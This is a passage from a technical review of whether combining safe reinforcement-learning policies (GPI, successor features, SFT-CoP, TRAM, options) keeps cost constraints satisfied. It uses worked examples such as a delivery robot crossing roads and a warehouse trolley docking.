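The remedy works at the junction because every source policy has zero cost from every state. Each action a source policy takes therefore has zero cost, and so does any sequence of such actions. With a positive budget, each source policy can incur some cost, and those costs can add up to more than the budget.

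The same reasoning applies when the lowest possible cost is above zero. If all the source policies minimise expected cost from every state, each of their actions starts a plan with the lowest possible expected cost, so the agent can switch between the policies freely without raising the expected total. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves a similar result for long-run average reward. If several policies are optimal, an agent that picks any of their actions in each state, even at random, is also optimal. The result assumes that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring group of states. Source policies that merely stay within a budget usually don't minimise cost, so these results do not cover them.

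The words "from every state" are essential. Suppose the north path bends beside a canal. The north policy turns at the bend, while the south policy always drives straight ahead, which is harmless on the south path. Both policies are safe when they start at the junction. But once the robot is on the north path, the restricted rule lets it drive straight into the canal, because the south policy would do that there. It will do so if the new objective rewards this enough. An engineer who tested each source policy only along its own route would not find this problem.

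Stochastic source policies weaken the restriction further. A Gaussian policy, for example, gives every action some probability, so extreme actions are rare among the candidates drawn from it but still possible.

### Why the composed policy is not a mixture of its sources

Both failures become easier to see when one counts how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. This record is the policy's occupancy. Chehade and colleagues use the discounted version:

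$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(S_t=s, A_t=a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to 1. If $c(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $s$, the expected discounted cost of the policy is

$$C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) explains that a policy's value is linear in its occupancy but generally not in its action probabilities. If the composed policy's occupancy were a weighted average of the sources' occupancies, its cost would therefore be the same weighted average of their costs, and would be within the budget if all of theirs were.

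An agent can achieve such an average by picking one source policy at random at the start of each episode and keeping to it, as *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. GPI, by contrast, lets the agent change policies partway through. For the two roads, the expected number of times each policy takes each action is:

| Policy | Cross first | Stay at first | Cross second | Stay at second | Cost |
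|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal mixture of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| GPI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In any mixture of policies A and B, the two crossing entries add up to 1. Under GPI they add up to 2, because the robot behaves like policy A at the first road and like policy B at the second. No choice of weights can therefore produce the last row.

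On a graph with the probability of crossing the first road on one axis and the second road on the other, the possible policies fill a square. Policies A and B are at opposite corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their mixtures lie on the diagonal between them. The budget allows only the diagonal and the triangle below it, but GPI produces the policy at the corner (1, 1). *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the possible occupancies in larger finite problems as a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape like the square but usually with many more dimensions. The source policies are a few points in that shape, and their mixtures may fill only a small part of it.

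Neither source policy ever takes the shortcut at the junction, so every mixture of them has zero occupancy on the shortcut, whereas GPI always takes it.

Chehade and colleagues measure how far a composed policy is from a mixture. Let $\omega_k$ be the discounted share of the time that source policy $k$ has the highest score. The mismatch is the sum of the absolute differences between the composed policy's occupancy and the mixture with those weights:

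$$\epsilon_{\text{stitch}} = \Big\lVert d^\pi - \sum_k \omega_k d^{\pi_k} \Big\rVert_1$$

Let $\rho$ be a convex measure of risk that changes by at most $L$ per unit of this distance. They prove that

$$\rho(d^\pi) \le \sum_k \omega_k\,\rho(d^{\pi_k}) + L\,\epsilon_{\text{stitch}}$$

In the two-road example, each road counts as half the trip, and $\rho$ is the average cost per road. Each source policy has a risk of 0.5. The mismatch is 1 for any weights. Moving some probability from a safe action to a risky one changes the distance by twice that amount, so $L$ is 0.5. The bound is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, which equals the composed policy's average cost per road.

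The mismatch therefore accounts for the whole violation in this case. It is less useful as a safety check, because estimating it requires running the composed policy, in simulation or in reality, and the same runs would give the cost directly.

### Applying GPI to cost alone

The GPI theorem does protect a budget if the agent applies it to the cost instead of the task reward. Let $Q_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ be the expected future cost of taking action $a$ and then following source policy $k$. The agent chooses

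$$\pi(s) \in \arg\min_a \min_k Q_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)$$

This is ordinary GPI with a reward of $-c$, so the theorem becomes

$$V_c^\pi(s) \le \min_k V_c^{\pi_k}(s)$$

From every state, the composed policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the safest source policy, so it meets the budget wherever at least one source policy does. The result also covers a ban on specific states. If every forbidden state has a cost of 1 and some source policy has an expected cost of zero from the starting state, the composed policy does too, so it has no chance of entering a forbidden state.

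*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) predicts a policy's cost by applying a second set of weights to the policy's successor features. When an obstacle moves, the agent can update only those weights.

The theorem's error term also applies to costs. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and errors of up to 0.01 in the cost values, the composed policy could have a cost 0.2 higher than that of the safest source policy, so the theorem guarantees a limit of 1 only where some source policy has a cost of 0.8 or less.

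The rule also minimises only one number, so if a robot has separate budgets for energy and collisions, applying GPI to the sum of the two costs limits only the sum. Suppose both budgets are 1 and the safest source policy has an energy cost of 1 and a collision cost of 1. The theorem would allow a composed policy with an energy cost of 1.5 and a collision cost of 0.3, because the total is below 2, even though this exceeds the energy budget.

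The main drawback is that the agent ignores its task. At the two roads, the robot stays on the pavement both times. It incurs less cost than either source policy, but it collects no parcels and gets no reward under any of the three objectives. At the junction, it has no preference between the north and south paths, although the south path gives twice the reward. If it could also stand still at no cost, it would have no reason to set off. To complete a task within a budget, the agent has to consider reward and cost together, for example by subtracting a weighted cost from each source policy's value.

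## Can the combination rule be changed so that it respects constraints?

The simplest change is to charge the agent for the cost it expects to incur. Let $\lambda$ be the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. In each state the agent chooses

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_k \Big[ Q_r^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_c^{\pi_k}(s,a) \Big]$$

where $Q_r^{\pi_k}$ and $Q_c^{\pi_k}$ are the expected future reward and cost of taking action $a$ and then following source policy $k$. This is still GPI, with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward. A price of zero gives plain GPI, and a very high price gives nearly the same choices as applying GPI to cost alone.

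### What a price on cost guarantees

The GPI theorem applies to the penalised reward. From every state, and for every source policy $\pi_k$,

$$V_r^\pi - \lambda V_c^\pi \;\ge\; V_r^{\pi_k} - \lambda V_c^{\pi_k}$$

Moving the costs to one side and dividing by $\lambda$ gives a limit on the composed policy's cost:

$$V_c^\pi \;\le\; V_c^{\pi_k} + \frac{V_r^\pi - V_r^{\pi_k}}{\lambda}$$

So the composed policy can incur more constraint cost than a source policy only if it also earns more reward, and the extra cost is at most the extra reward divided by the penalty weight on that cost. Plain GPI has no comparable guarantee.

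At the junction with the railway, the shortcut earns 3 more units of reward than the south path and incurs 1 more unit of cost, so any penalty above 3 per unit of cost keeps the robot off the railway. An engineer can also use the inequality without knowing how much reward the composed policy will earn. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, no policy can earn more than 10. With a penalty of 100, the composed policy's cost is then at most 0.1 above that of any source policy, so if the library's policies stay within a cost of 0.9, the composed policy stays within 1. The drawback is that an agent with this penalty will give up 1 unit of reward to avoid 0.01 units of cost.

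Estimation errors weaken the limit. If the reward values are off by up to $\epsilon_r$ and the cost values by up to $\epsilon_c$, the extra cost can grow by

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\epsilon_r}{\lambda} + \epsilon_c\right)$$

Increasing the weight on cost reduces the effect of reward errors, but cost errors have the same effect as when the agent applies GPI to cost alone.

### Why no price fits the two roads

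In the two-road example, each parcel is worth 1 and each crossing has a cost of 1, so with a penalty weight of $\lambda$ on cost, every crossing adds $1 - \lambda$ to the score. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the robot crosses both roads and uses twice its cost budget. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it crosses neither and collects nothing. No value of $\lambda$ leads it to cross exactly one road, although each source policy does.

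When the penalty per unit of cost is exactly 1, every choice has the same score, so the tie-breaking rule decides. A robot that breaks ties by flipping a fair coin at each road has an expected cost of 1, which meets the budget, but it crosses both roads a quarter of the time.

The difficulty arises because both parcels offer the same reward per unit of risk. If the first parcel were worth 1.5, any penalty between 1 and 1.5 per unit of risk would make the robot cross only the first road. But no penalty can make the robot take only some of several identical risks.

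The problem would be solved if the robot kept a running total of its cost and received a penalty $\lambda$ only for crossings that take the total above the limit of 1. At the first road, crossing and then following policy A is worth 1, and so is staying and then following policy B. Crossing and then following policy B is worth $2 - \lambda$, because the second crossing exceeds the limit. With any penalty above 1, the robot crosses one road and then stops. However, the agent now has to know how much each source policy would exceed the limit from every state and every running total, and successor features learned for the original cost do not provide this.

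### How SFT-CoP sets the price

The right weight $\lambda$ on the cost changes with the objective. If a new task doubles every reward, for example, $\lambda$ has to double too. Feng and colleagues therefore estimate $\lambda$ for each new task in their method, Successor Feature Transfer for Constrained Policies (SFT-CoP). They require a safety utility to reach a threshold $\tau$ instead of capping a cost, so their agent adds $\lambda$ times the utility instead of subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost. Both lead to the same choices when the utility is 1 minus the cost.

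The target weight on the constraint is the optimal Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$. For any weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the highest penalised value $V_r + \lambda(V_c - \tau)$ that a policy can reach is an upper bound on the reward of any safe policy, because a safe policy has $V_c \ge \tau$ and the added term cannot lower its score. The multiplier $\lambda^*$ minimises this upper bound. If a safe policy exists, the minimum equals the best reward that any safe policy can earn.

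For the two roads, the upper limit is $2 - \lambda$ when the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 1 and $\lambda$ when it is above 1. The limit is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, so the optimal multiplier is 1. At that value the robot has no preference among its options, so even a perfect estimate of the multiplier would leave the choice to the tie-breaking rule.

Feng and colleagues prove a bound for an agent that uses an estimate $\tilde\lambda$. With $Q_\lambda = Q_r + \lambda(Q_c - \tau)$ for the penalised action value, $\pi^*$ for the best safe policy and $\pi$ for the composed one, the bound is

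$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_{\lambda^*}^{\pi^*} - Q_{\tilde\lambda}^{\pi} \le \min_i \Big[ \tfrac{2}{1-\gamma}\big(&\phi_{\max}\lVert w_r - w_{r,i}\rVert + \phi_{\max}\lVert \lambda^* w_c - \lambda_i^* w_{c,i}\rVert \\
&+ |\lambda^* - \tilde\lambda| + \epsilon(1+\tilde\lambda)\big) + 2\tau|\lambda^* - \lambda_i^*| \Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $w_r$ and $w_c$ are the new task's weights for reward and utility, and the subscript $i$ marks the same quantities for source task $i$.

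| Term | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| $\phi_{\max}\lVert w_r - w_{r,i}\rVert$ | The new task rewards different things from the source task |
| $\phi_{\max}\lVert \lambda^* w_c - \lambda_i^* w_{c,i}\rVert$ | The two tasks define safety differently or put a different price on it |
| $\lvert\lambda^* - \tilde\lambda\rvert$ | The agent has estimated the price badly |
| $\epsilon(1+\tilde\lambda)$ | The action values are inaccurate, and a high price magnifies errors in safety |
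| $2\tau\lvert\lambda^* - \lambda_i^*\rvert$ | The constraint is much harder to meet in one task than in the other |

Without a constraint, the bound reduces to the reward difference and a simpler error term, as in the theorem by Barreto and colleagues. The bound shows why the multiplier matters, but it does not guarantee that the composed policy is safe, because extra reward can make up for missing safety in the penalised value. In the two-road example with $\lambda^* = 1$, the penalised value is the reward minus the cost, plus 1. This equals 1 whether the robot crosses both roads, one or none, so even a bound of zero would not rule out a cost of twice the budget.

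### Estimating the price from the library

Finding $\lambda^*$ exactly would require the best policy for the new task, which is what the agent is trying to avoid learning. Feng and colleagues search over the source policies instead. Starting from a price of zero, their algorithm picks the source policy $\pi_i$ with the highest penalised value and then adjusts the price according to how safe that policy is:

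$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda - \eta\,(V_c^{\pi_i} - \tau)\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier on the safety constraint increases when the chosen policy falls below the safety threshold and decreases when the policy exceeds it. The multiplier converges if the step sizes $\eta$ shrink at a suitable rate.

The paper's formula for this update uses the reward value $V_r$ where the derivation requires the safety value $V_c$. The same substitution appears in the algorithm listing and the convergence proof. As printed, the update would lower the safety penalty whenever a source policy earned a high reward, whether or not the policy was safe. This may be a misprint, but anyone implementing the method should use $V_c$.

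The convergence result also assumes that some mixture of the source policies is safe on the new task. If every source policy falls short of the safety threshold, so does every mixture, and the penalty weight on the constraint grows without limit.

The opposite case, where every source policy meets the threshold on the new task, is more troubling. Whichever policy the algorithm picks has $V_c \ge \tau$, so the price stays at zero and the agent follows plain GPI, which can break the limit. In the two-road example, policies A and B each use exactly the budget, so the estimated price is zero and the robot crosses both roads. The estimate reflects only whether each source policy is safe on its own, so it does not account for violations caused by combining them.

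Feng and colleagues recompute the multiplier during a run because its optimal value depends on the current state. This doesn't help the robot, because at the second road the algorithm compares each source policy's remaining cost with the full budget. Both costs are within it, so the algorithm again sets the multiplier to zero.

### SFT-CoP in experiments

The experiments nevertheless show a clear safety benefit. Feng and colleagues tested SFT-CoP in three simulated settings, with ten independent runs in each:

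- Four-Room is a 13-by-13 grid with traps, a goal and 18 objects of three types, whose rewards change from task to task. The agent works through 128 tasks, with 20,000 steps of practice on each.
- Reacher is the arm with six unsafe circles in its workspace.
- SafetyGym has a robot that must reach a goal in a room with two traps. It can also press two buttons for reward, one of them inside a trap. Four tasks assign different rewards to the buttons.

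SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures. The other methods included GPI with the cost added to the reward, the risk-aware method of Gimelfarb and colleagues, and two constrained learners that reuse nothing from earlier tasks and had not converged within the training allowed. In Four-Room, many of SFT-CoP's remaining failures came from exploration, since the agent took a random action 12% of the time. When the researchers switched exploration off after task 64, failures almost stopped.

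They also ran Four-Room with the price fixed at 0, which ignores cost, and at 1, which subtracts cost from the reward without scaling it. Both led to more failures than an estimated price. This is unsurprising, because a trap costs 0.1 and an object can be worth up to 1, so even at a price of 1 an agent gains by stepping into a trap for any object worth more than 0.1. Failures also rose when the price was estimated less often, but they were still far fewer than with either fixed price.

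In another test, the agent kept the estimated price and carried over its successor features but did not compare source policies. It failed about as often as the full method but collected less reward. The safety benefit therefore seems to come from the price, and the extra reward from GPI.

Two features of the experiments limit what they show about composition. The agents continued to learn on every task, so the results do not isolate the effect of combining a fixed library. The thresholds also allowed almost no cost. In Four-Room, the allowed total was 0.000005, a tiny fraction of the cost of one trap. Source policies learned by trial and error probably exceeded that figure slightly, which would have raised the price. The experiments therefore do not test the case where every source policy fits comfortably within a budget and the estimated price is zero.

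### Penalising variance

Gimelfarb and colleagues leave the constraint out and use a mean-variance rule, which penalises the variance of the return. Successor features help here too. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a policy's discounted feature totals, the variance of its return under weights $w$ is $w^\top \Sigma w$, so a score of this kind has the form

$$\psi^\top w - \kappa\, w^\top \Sigma w$$

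where $\kappa$ sets the aversion to risk. The agent can recompute the score for any new $w$ without running the policy again.

A variance penalty works when danger makes the return unpredictable. A trap that does nothing 95% of the time and costs 2 the rest of the time has an expected cost of 0.1 and a variance of 0.19, so the penalty discourages the agent from stepping on it. If the trap always costs 0.1, the expected cost is the same, but the variance is zero and the penalty disappears. Feng and colleagues used fixed-cost traps in their main Four-Room tests, and the risk-aware agent did not avoid unsafe objects. When they switched to traps that went off 5% of the time, SFT-CoP and the risk-aware method were about equally safe.

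Penalising variance can also discourage harmless behaviour. In a version of Four-Room where some objects gave a positive reward 5% of the time, the risk-aware agent avoided those objects. Chehade and colleagues add that a path through a danger zone may have a steady return while a safe path has a variable one. If the dangerous path always returns 10 and the safe path returns 8 or 12 with equal probability, a mean-variance rule selects the dangerous path for any positive $\kappa$.

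### How TRAM penalises each source policy

Chehade and colleagues wanted a rule that could handle a risk nobody had specified during training. TRAM, short for Test-time Risk Adaptation via Mixture of Agents, gives each combination of source policy $j$ and action $a$ the score

$$S_j(s,a) = Q^{\pi_j}(s,a) - c\,\rho(d^{\pi_j})$$

and takes the action with the highest score under any source policy. The function $\rho$ measures the risk of the source policy's occupancy, and here $c$ is the weight on that risk. For a danger zone, they suggest $\rho = -\log(\tau - x)$, where $x$ is the discounted share of time the source policy spends in the zone and $\tau$ is the most they will tolerate. With $\tau = 0.2$, a source policy that never enters the zone has a risk of 1.6, one that spends 19% of its time there has a risk of 4.6, and the risk grows without limit as the share approaches 20%.

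The agent computes $\rho$ once for each source policy and then reuses it. This makes the rule fast and allows measures of risk that cannot be written as a sum over steps, such as the distance from a reference behaviour. But each source policy's penalty is the same for every state and action. It therefore affects which source policy's values the agent relies on, and cannot distinguish a safe action from a dangerous one under the same policy.

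At the railway junction, neither source policy ever crosses the line, so both receive the same penalty and the shortcut still has the highest score, whatever the weight $c$. At the two roads, policies A and B are equally risky, so their penalties cancel and the robot crosses both roads. Penalizing each action's expected cost would stop the robot from crossing the railway, because $Q_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ includes the cost of the shortcut.

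TRAM can also exclude any source policy whose risk exceeds a tolerance $\delta$. Both road-crossing policies pass this screen when $\delta$ equals the budget, so screening does not help in that example. More generally, under the stitching correction of Chehade and colleagues, the composed policy's risk is at most $\delta + L\,\epsilon_{\text{stitch}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{stitch}}$ is the mismatch between the composed policy's occupancy and a mixture of the sources' occupancies. Screening controls only the $\delta$ term. Chehade and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their score a surrogate for the risk of the policy the agent follows.

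### What TRAM's theorem covers

The main theorem compares TRAM's policy $\pi_T$ with $\pi^*$, the policy that would earn the most on the new task if nobody cared about risk:

$$\tilde Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) - \tilde Q^{\pi_T}(s,a) \le \min_j \big\{ \Delta_j(s,a) + 2Lc \big\}$$

$\tilde Q$ is a policy's action value minus $c$ times its risk. The term $\Delta_j$ is the discounted sum of how much the new reward differs from the reward of source task $j$ along the path of $\pi^*$. This is sharper than comparing the rewards everywhere because it excludes differences in states that $\pi^*$ never visits.

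The other term provides little information about safety. The constant $L$ limits how fast risk can change as the occupancy changes, and $2L$ is the largest difference in risk that any two policies could have under that limit. The theorem thus allows for this worst case, and the allowance grows as the engineer puts more weight on risk.

The proof also has a gap. It first shows that the composed policy's reward is at least as high as the best penalised value in the library, which is true if risk is never negative. It then treats that value as a lower limit on the composed policy's penalised value, without subtracting the composed policy's own risk. This step can fail in the two-road example. If the risk is the total cost and $c = 3$, each source policy has a penalised value of 1 − 3 = −2, while the composed policy has 2 − 6 = −4. Repairing the step adds the composed policy's risk to the right-hand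 side of the theorem, but that risk is what an engineer wants to limit. The argument still gives a lower limit on reward.

Chehade and colleagues also argue that source policies should ignore risk during training, because cautious training can make all the policies alike and may remove a behaviour that a later task needs. They prove that a library of risk-neutral policies is best in the worst case, but the proof assumes that every mixture of cautious policies is also a mixture of risk-neutral ones. This assumption can easily be false. If crossing a railway is always the fastest route, every risk-neutral policy crosses it, and no mixture of them contains the detour that a cautious policy would have learned. Applying GPI to cost alone also guarantees nothing unless at least one source policy is safe. When engineers can guess some of the hazards in advance, a mixed library, with some policies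 trained for caution and others for reward, seems better.

### TRAM in experiments

In small grids, TRAM avoided danger zones that a variance penalty and plain GPI both failed to avoid. It also took high-reward paths when no risk was present, while policies trained to be risk-averse stayed cautious throughout.

TRAM is also the modified rule that cut the robot arm's failures from 85% to 26%. Chehade and colleagues ran a second test of continuous movement in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks for safe-learning research. A robot had to reach a fixed goal, and a circular barrier of radius 0.18 lay on the straight line between the centre of the arena and that goal. Over 1,000 episodes, the robot hit the barrier with probability 0.502 under plain GPI and 0.209 under TRAM. A variance penalty helped only modestly. Sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so the difference is not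 due to chance within this setup. However, all the methods shared one library, and Chehade and colleagues do not give error bars across training runs for every experiment, so the size of the benefit with other libraries is uncertain.

The comparison included a simplified, one-step baseline in the style of SFT-CoP. Chehade and colleagues report that this baseline entered a "collapsed-task regime", which probably means that the robot stopped pursuing its goal, as the delivery robot does when the price is above 1. They left the baseline out of one of their two safety comparisons because it offered no valid trade-off between reward and risk. Its failure is weak evidence of how SFT-CoP would have done, because the baseline was not Feng and colleagues' full algorithm.

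The last experiment applied the same idea to text. Two 7-billion-parameter language models proposed answers to prompts from a public dataset. A reward model scored the answers, and a penalty discouraged answers that strayed from the behaviour of a safe reference model. Choosing by reward alone gave the highest reward-model scores, but GPT-4, as judge, preferred TRAM's answers overall. This suggests the penalty limited over-optimisation of the reward model. The result is weak evidence about safety, because GPT-4 compared the answers by preference and did not measure harm. Chehade and colleagues also note that their occupancy theorem doesn't cover this experiment.

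### Policies that take the budget as an input

If only the budget changes, an agent may not need to combine policies. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a single policy that receives the budget $d$ along with the state. Its example is a car that drives under one budget on an empty highway and another in a crowded city.

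The agent practises under a few budgets and has to estimate action values for the rest. Yao and colleagues assume that these values split into two parts:

$$Q(s,a \mid d) = \psi(s,a)^\top z(d)$$

The vector $\psi$ depends on the state and action, and $z$ depends only on the budget. This resembles successor features, with the budget taking the place of the task weights. If $z$ is close to a polynomial in $d$ and the training budgets are evenly spaced, the estimation error shrinks as more training budgets are added. Yao and colleagues use this to bound how far the policy can exceed a budget not used in training, but they do not guarantee that it stays within that budget.

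*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model, RCDT, on a fixed set of recorded runs. RCDT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It predicts the next action from recent states and actions and from targets for the remaining reward and cost. After each step, the program subtracts that step's reward and cost from the targets, so the model receives the running total that GPI lacks. At the two roads, the cost target would start at 1 unit and fall to 0 after the first crossing.

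Having that information does not force the model to act on it. A theorem by Bai and colleagues relates the model's reliability to how well the recorded data cover the requested combination of reward and cost. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of that exact combination in the data, $H$ the length of a run and $\varepsilon$ the chance that a step departs from deterministic behaviour. They bound the gap between target and outcome by a constant times

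$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

In a fully deterministic environment the gap is zero, provided the data contain the combination. But with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the expression is 1,020, while the budgets in their tests range from 10 to 80. The inequality as printed also limits how far the cost can fall below its target, whereas a safety guarantee needs to limit how far the cost can rise above it.

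Bai and colleagues tested RCDT on 34 simulated tasks, using the same policy for three different budgets on each task. Its average cost in each of the three groups of tasks was between 68% and 95% of the budget. On 5 of the 34 individual tasks, however, the average cost exceeded the budget, and in the worst case it was 2.46 times the budget. An earlier model that received the same targets but lacked RCDT's cost penalty and data reweighting exceeded the budget on 11 tasks. These models can adjust to a new budget without retraining, but they are tied to the reward in their training data, so they do not solve the problem of a new objective.

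### Searching a wider family of policies

Forward-backward representations can supply a policy for any reward, but these policies are usually deterministic. Under a constraint, the best policy may have to be random, like the robot that flips a coin at each road. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for randomness during training, which yields a family of policies ranging from deterministic to uniformly random. For a new objective, the agent samples 1,024 policies from the family, predicts each policy's occupancy and keeps the one with the best predicted score.

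They prove that, with exact training, the family contains a nearly optimal policy for any differentiable function of the occupancy. A hard constraint is not differentiable, because the score changes abruptly when a policy crosses the limit. The proof shows that the family includes every policy that gives each action some probability in every state. That may be enough for a budget with some slack, but not for a strict ban, because such policies will sometimes take the forbidden action.

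The experiments offer little evidence about safety constraints. In a toy problem, the agent chose a point in a plane and stayed there. Its objective was to land in a target region as often as possible, but less than 90% of the time. A deterministic policy lands there always or never, so the task requires a random one. The new method with its most accurate occupancy model scored 0.65 ± 0.52 over three runs, and the other variants scored zero. But this constraint limits the reward itself, so the agent never had to weigh reward against a separate cost. On constrained versions of four larger movement tasks, the new method's margins of error overlapped with those of ordinary forward-backward methods.

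In *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Cannon, Gresavage and colleagues (2024) also extended successor features. They gave each feature its own network, whereas earlier designs shared one network among all the features. They trained an agent to inspect a simulated satellite while using little fuel, and left safety to a separate backup controller, which overrode any action that would have led to an unsafe state.

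After 7.5 million training steps, the agent with separate networks used 12.3 units of fuel on average, compared with 40.8 for a shared network, and it also scored higher on inspection. By 10 million steps, the fuel use of the agent with separate networks had risen to 29.5 and varied widely between episodes. Together, the separate networks also had nearly five times as many parameters as the shared one, which may explain part of the advantage. Fuel was a weighted term in the reward, with no limit on how much the agent could use, and the backup controller enforced the safety limits.

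## Does a sequence of safe options stay safe?

An agent that uses GPI can switch source policies at every step. An agent that runs options follows each option until it ends, so engineers have fewer switches to check. They can also test each option before adding it to the library, but other options may later leave the agent in states that the test did not cover.

An option is a triple $o = (I_o, \pi_o, \beta_o)$. The set $I_o$ contains the states where the option may start, $\pi_o$ is its policy, and $\beta_o(s)$ is the probability that it ends on reaching state $s$. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) describes the usual way to run options, called call-and-return. A higher-level policy picks an option, the agent follows it until it ends, and the higher-level policy picks again. Some agents can also interrupt an option before it ends.

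*The Option Keyboard Combining Skills in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) uses the most general definition of an option, in which the policy and ending rule may depend on everything that has happened since the option began, but on nothing earlier. An option can therefore track its own cost, but not the cost that earlier options incurred.

### Options that share one safe set

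Let $C$ be a set of states that contains no forbidden state. Suppose every option keeps $C$ invariant, meaning that from any state in $C$, every action the option's policy might take leads only to states in $C$. Then an agent that starts in $C$ never reaches a forbidden state, no matter what order it runs the options in or when it switches between them.

The proof is by induction on time steps. The agent is in $C$ at step 0. If it is in $C$ at step $t$, one of the options chooses its next action, and every option's actions from $C$ keep it in $C$. The agent is therefore in $C$ at step $t+1$, and so at every step.

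The proof does not depend on how the higher-level policy chooses options. If that policy were badly trained or even random, the agent might achieve nothing, but it would stay safe. Engineers can also add an option to the library after checking that option alone. Without a shared safe set, they would have to consider sequences of options, and 20 options can form 3.2 million sequences of length five.

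The theorem explains why the robot in the earlier example drove into the canal. The north and south policies did not share a safe set that included both paths. The theorem covers only actions that the options themselves take, so an agent that applies GPI to the same policies could still choose a shortcut that none of them uses.

Every option must behave safely throughout $C$, including in places it would never visit on its own. This can make options cautious or increase the training they need. Klissarov and colleagues note that limiting an agent to a fixed set of options can exclude the best behaviour even without a safety requirement.

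### When one option ends where the next is unsafe

Suppose a warehouse trolley has two options. "Cruise" drives along an aisle at up to 3 metres per second and ends at a line on the floor. "Dock" takes over at the line and stops the trolley before the edge of a loading platform, 2 metres past the line. The trolley brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop from speed $v$.

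In tests, cruise never hits anything on its way to the line. Dock never goes over the edge if it starts at 2 metres per second or less, because it then needs at most 2 metres to stop. But when the trolley runs cruise and then dock, it can reach the line at 3 metres per second. At that speed it needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it goes over the edge.

An engineer could exclude speeds above 2 metres per second from dock's starting set. The higher-level policy would then not start dock above that speed, but no other option could stop the trolley in time either, so the engineer would also have to change cruise.

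A sequence of options is safe if each option is safe from a known set of starting states and can end only in states from which every option that may follow is safe. The proof is again by induction, but on options instead of time steps. This condition is easier to meet than requiring a shared safe set, but it assumes that each option runs to completion. If the higher-level policy can interrupt an option, the next option may start from any state along the way.

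For the trolley, a shared safe set is all states where the distance to the edge is at least $v^2/2$. A version of cruise that stays in this set reaches the line at no more than 2 metres per second, and the higher-level policy can safely interrupt it anywhere in the aisle.

### Training options to hand over well

*Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a simulated racing car. The tracks consist of five kinds of segment, such as straights and sharp right turns, and the car has one option for each. If each option learns only to reach the end of its own segment, the car may finish a segment close to a wall and facing it, which makes the next segment hard to complete.

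They therefore train the options against an adversary that chooses which segment comes next. Let $V(s,\sigma)$ be the value of state $s$ during segment $\sigma$. Leaving aside the change of coordinates between segments, the options learn to satisfy

$$V(s,\sigma) = \max_a \Big\{ R_\sigma(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\sigma)\big] \Big\}$$

If the segment is unfinished at $s'$, $U(s',\sigma)$ is $V(s',\sigma)$. If the car has just finished it, $U(s',\sigma)$ is the lowest value of $V(s',\sigma')$ over all the segments $\sigma'$ that could follow. An option therefore has a higher value if it ends in a state where even the worst next segment has a high value.

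Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm converges to the optimal values of this game when there are finitely many states and actions. They tested two versions for continuous states on sequences of up to 5 rooms for a simple robot and up to 25 track segments for the car. Both versions outperformed four other methods, whether the subtasks were chosen at random or by a search for the hardest sequence.

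One of the weaker methods trained each option from the states where other options had actually ended, but did not reward the option for ending in a good state itself. The method still could not complete long sequences, so preparing an option for bad starting states is not enough if earlier options keep producing states that are too difficult. An earlier approach has the same problem. It leaves the options fixed and trains extra policies to move the agent from the end of one option to a good start for the next, but no such policy could save, for example, a trolley travelling at 3 metres per second with 2 metres left.

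These results concern worst-case reward, which for the racing car was based on its distance from the exit, plus a bonus for completing the segment. The same method could produce a safety guarantee if the reward were −1 for entering a forbidden state and 0 otherwise. States with a worst-case value of exactly 0 would then meet the handover condition above. However, a neural network's estimate could not show that the value was exactly 0.

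*Safe Option-Critic* is an earlier attempt to make options safer, and it does not address handovers. Jain and colleagues add a penalty to the learning objective based on the temporal difference error $\delta$, the gap between the value the agent predicted and the reward it received plus its next prediction. For an initial state $s_0$ and option $\omega_0$, the agent maximises

$$Q(s_0,\omega_0) - \psi\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2\big]$$

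where $\psi$ sets the strength of the penalty. They assume that options can start in any state and that each option looks after its own safety, so the penalty leaves the rule for ending an option unchanged.

In a grid of four rooms, a slippery patch gave random rewards between −15 and 15, with the same average as ordinary floor. The agent learned to avoid the patch, and its returns varied less. The method also beat ordinary options in three Atari games. But like the variance penalty of Gimelfarb and colleagues, it can overlook a hazard that always reduces reward by the same amount. The objective also doesn't require the options to keep cost below a limit.

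### How small risks and separate budgets add up

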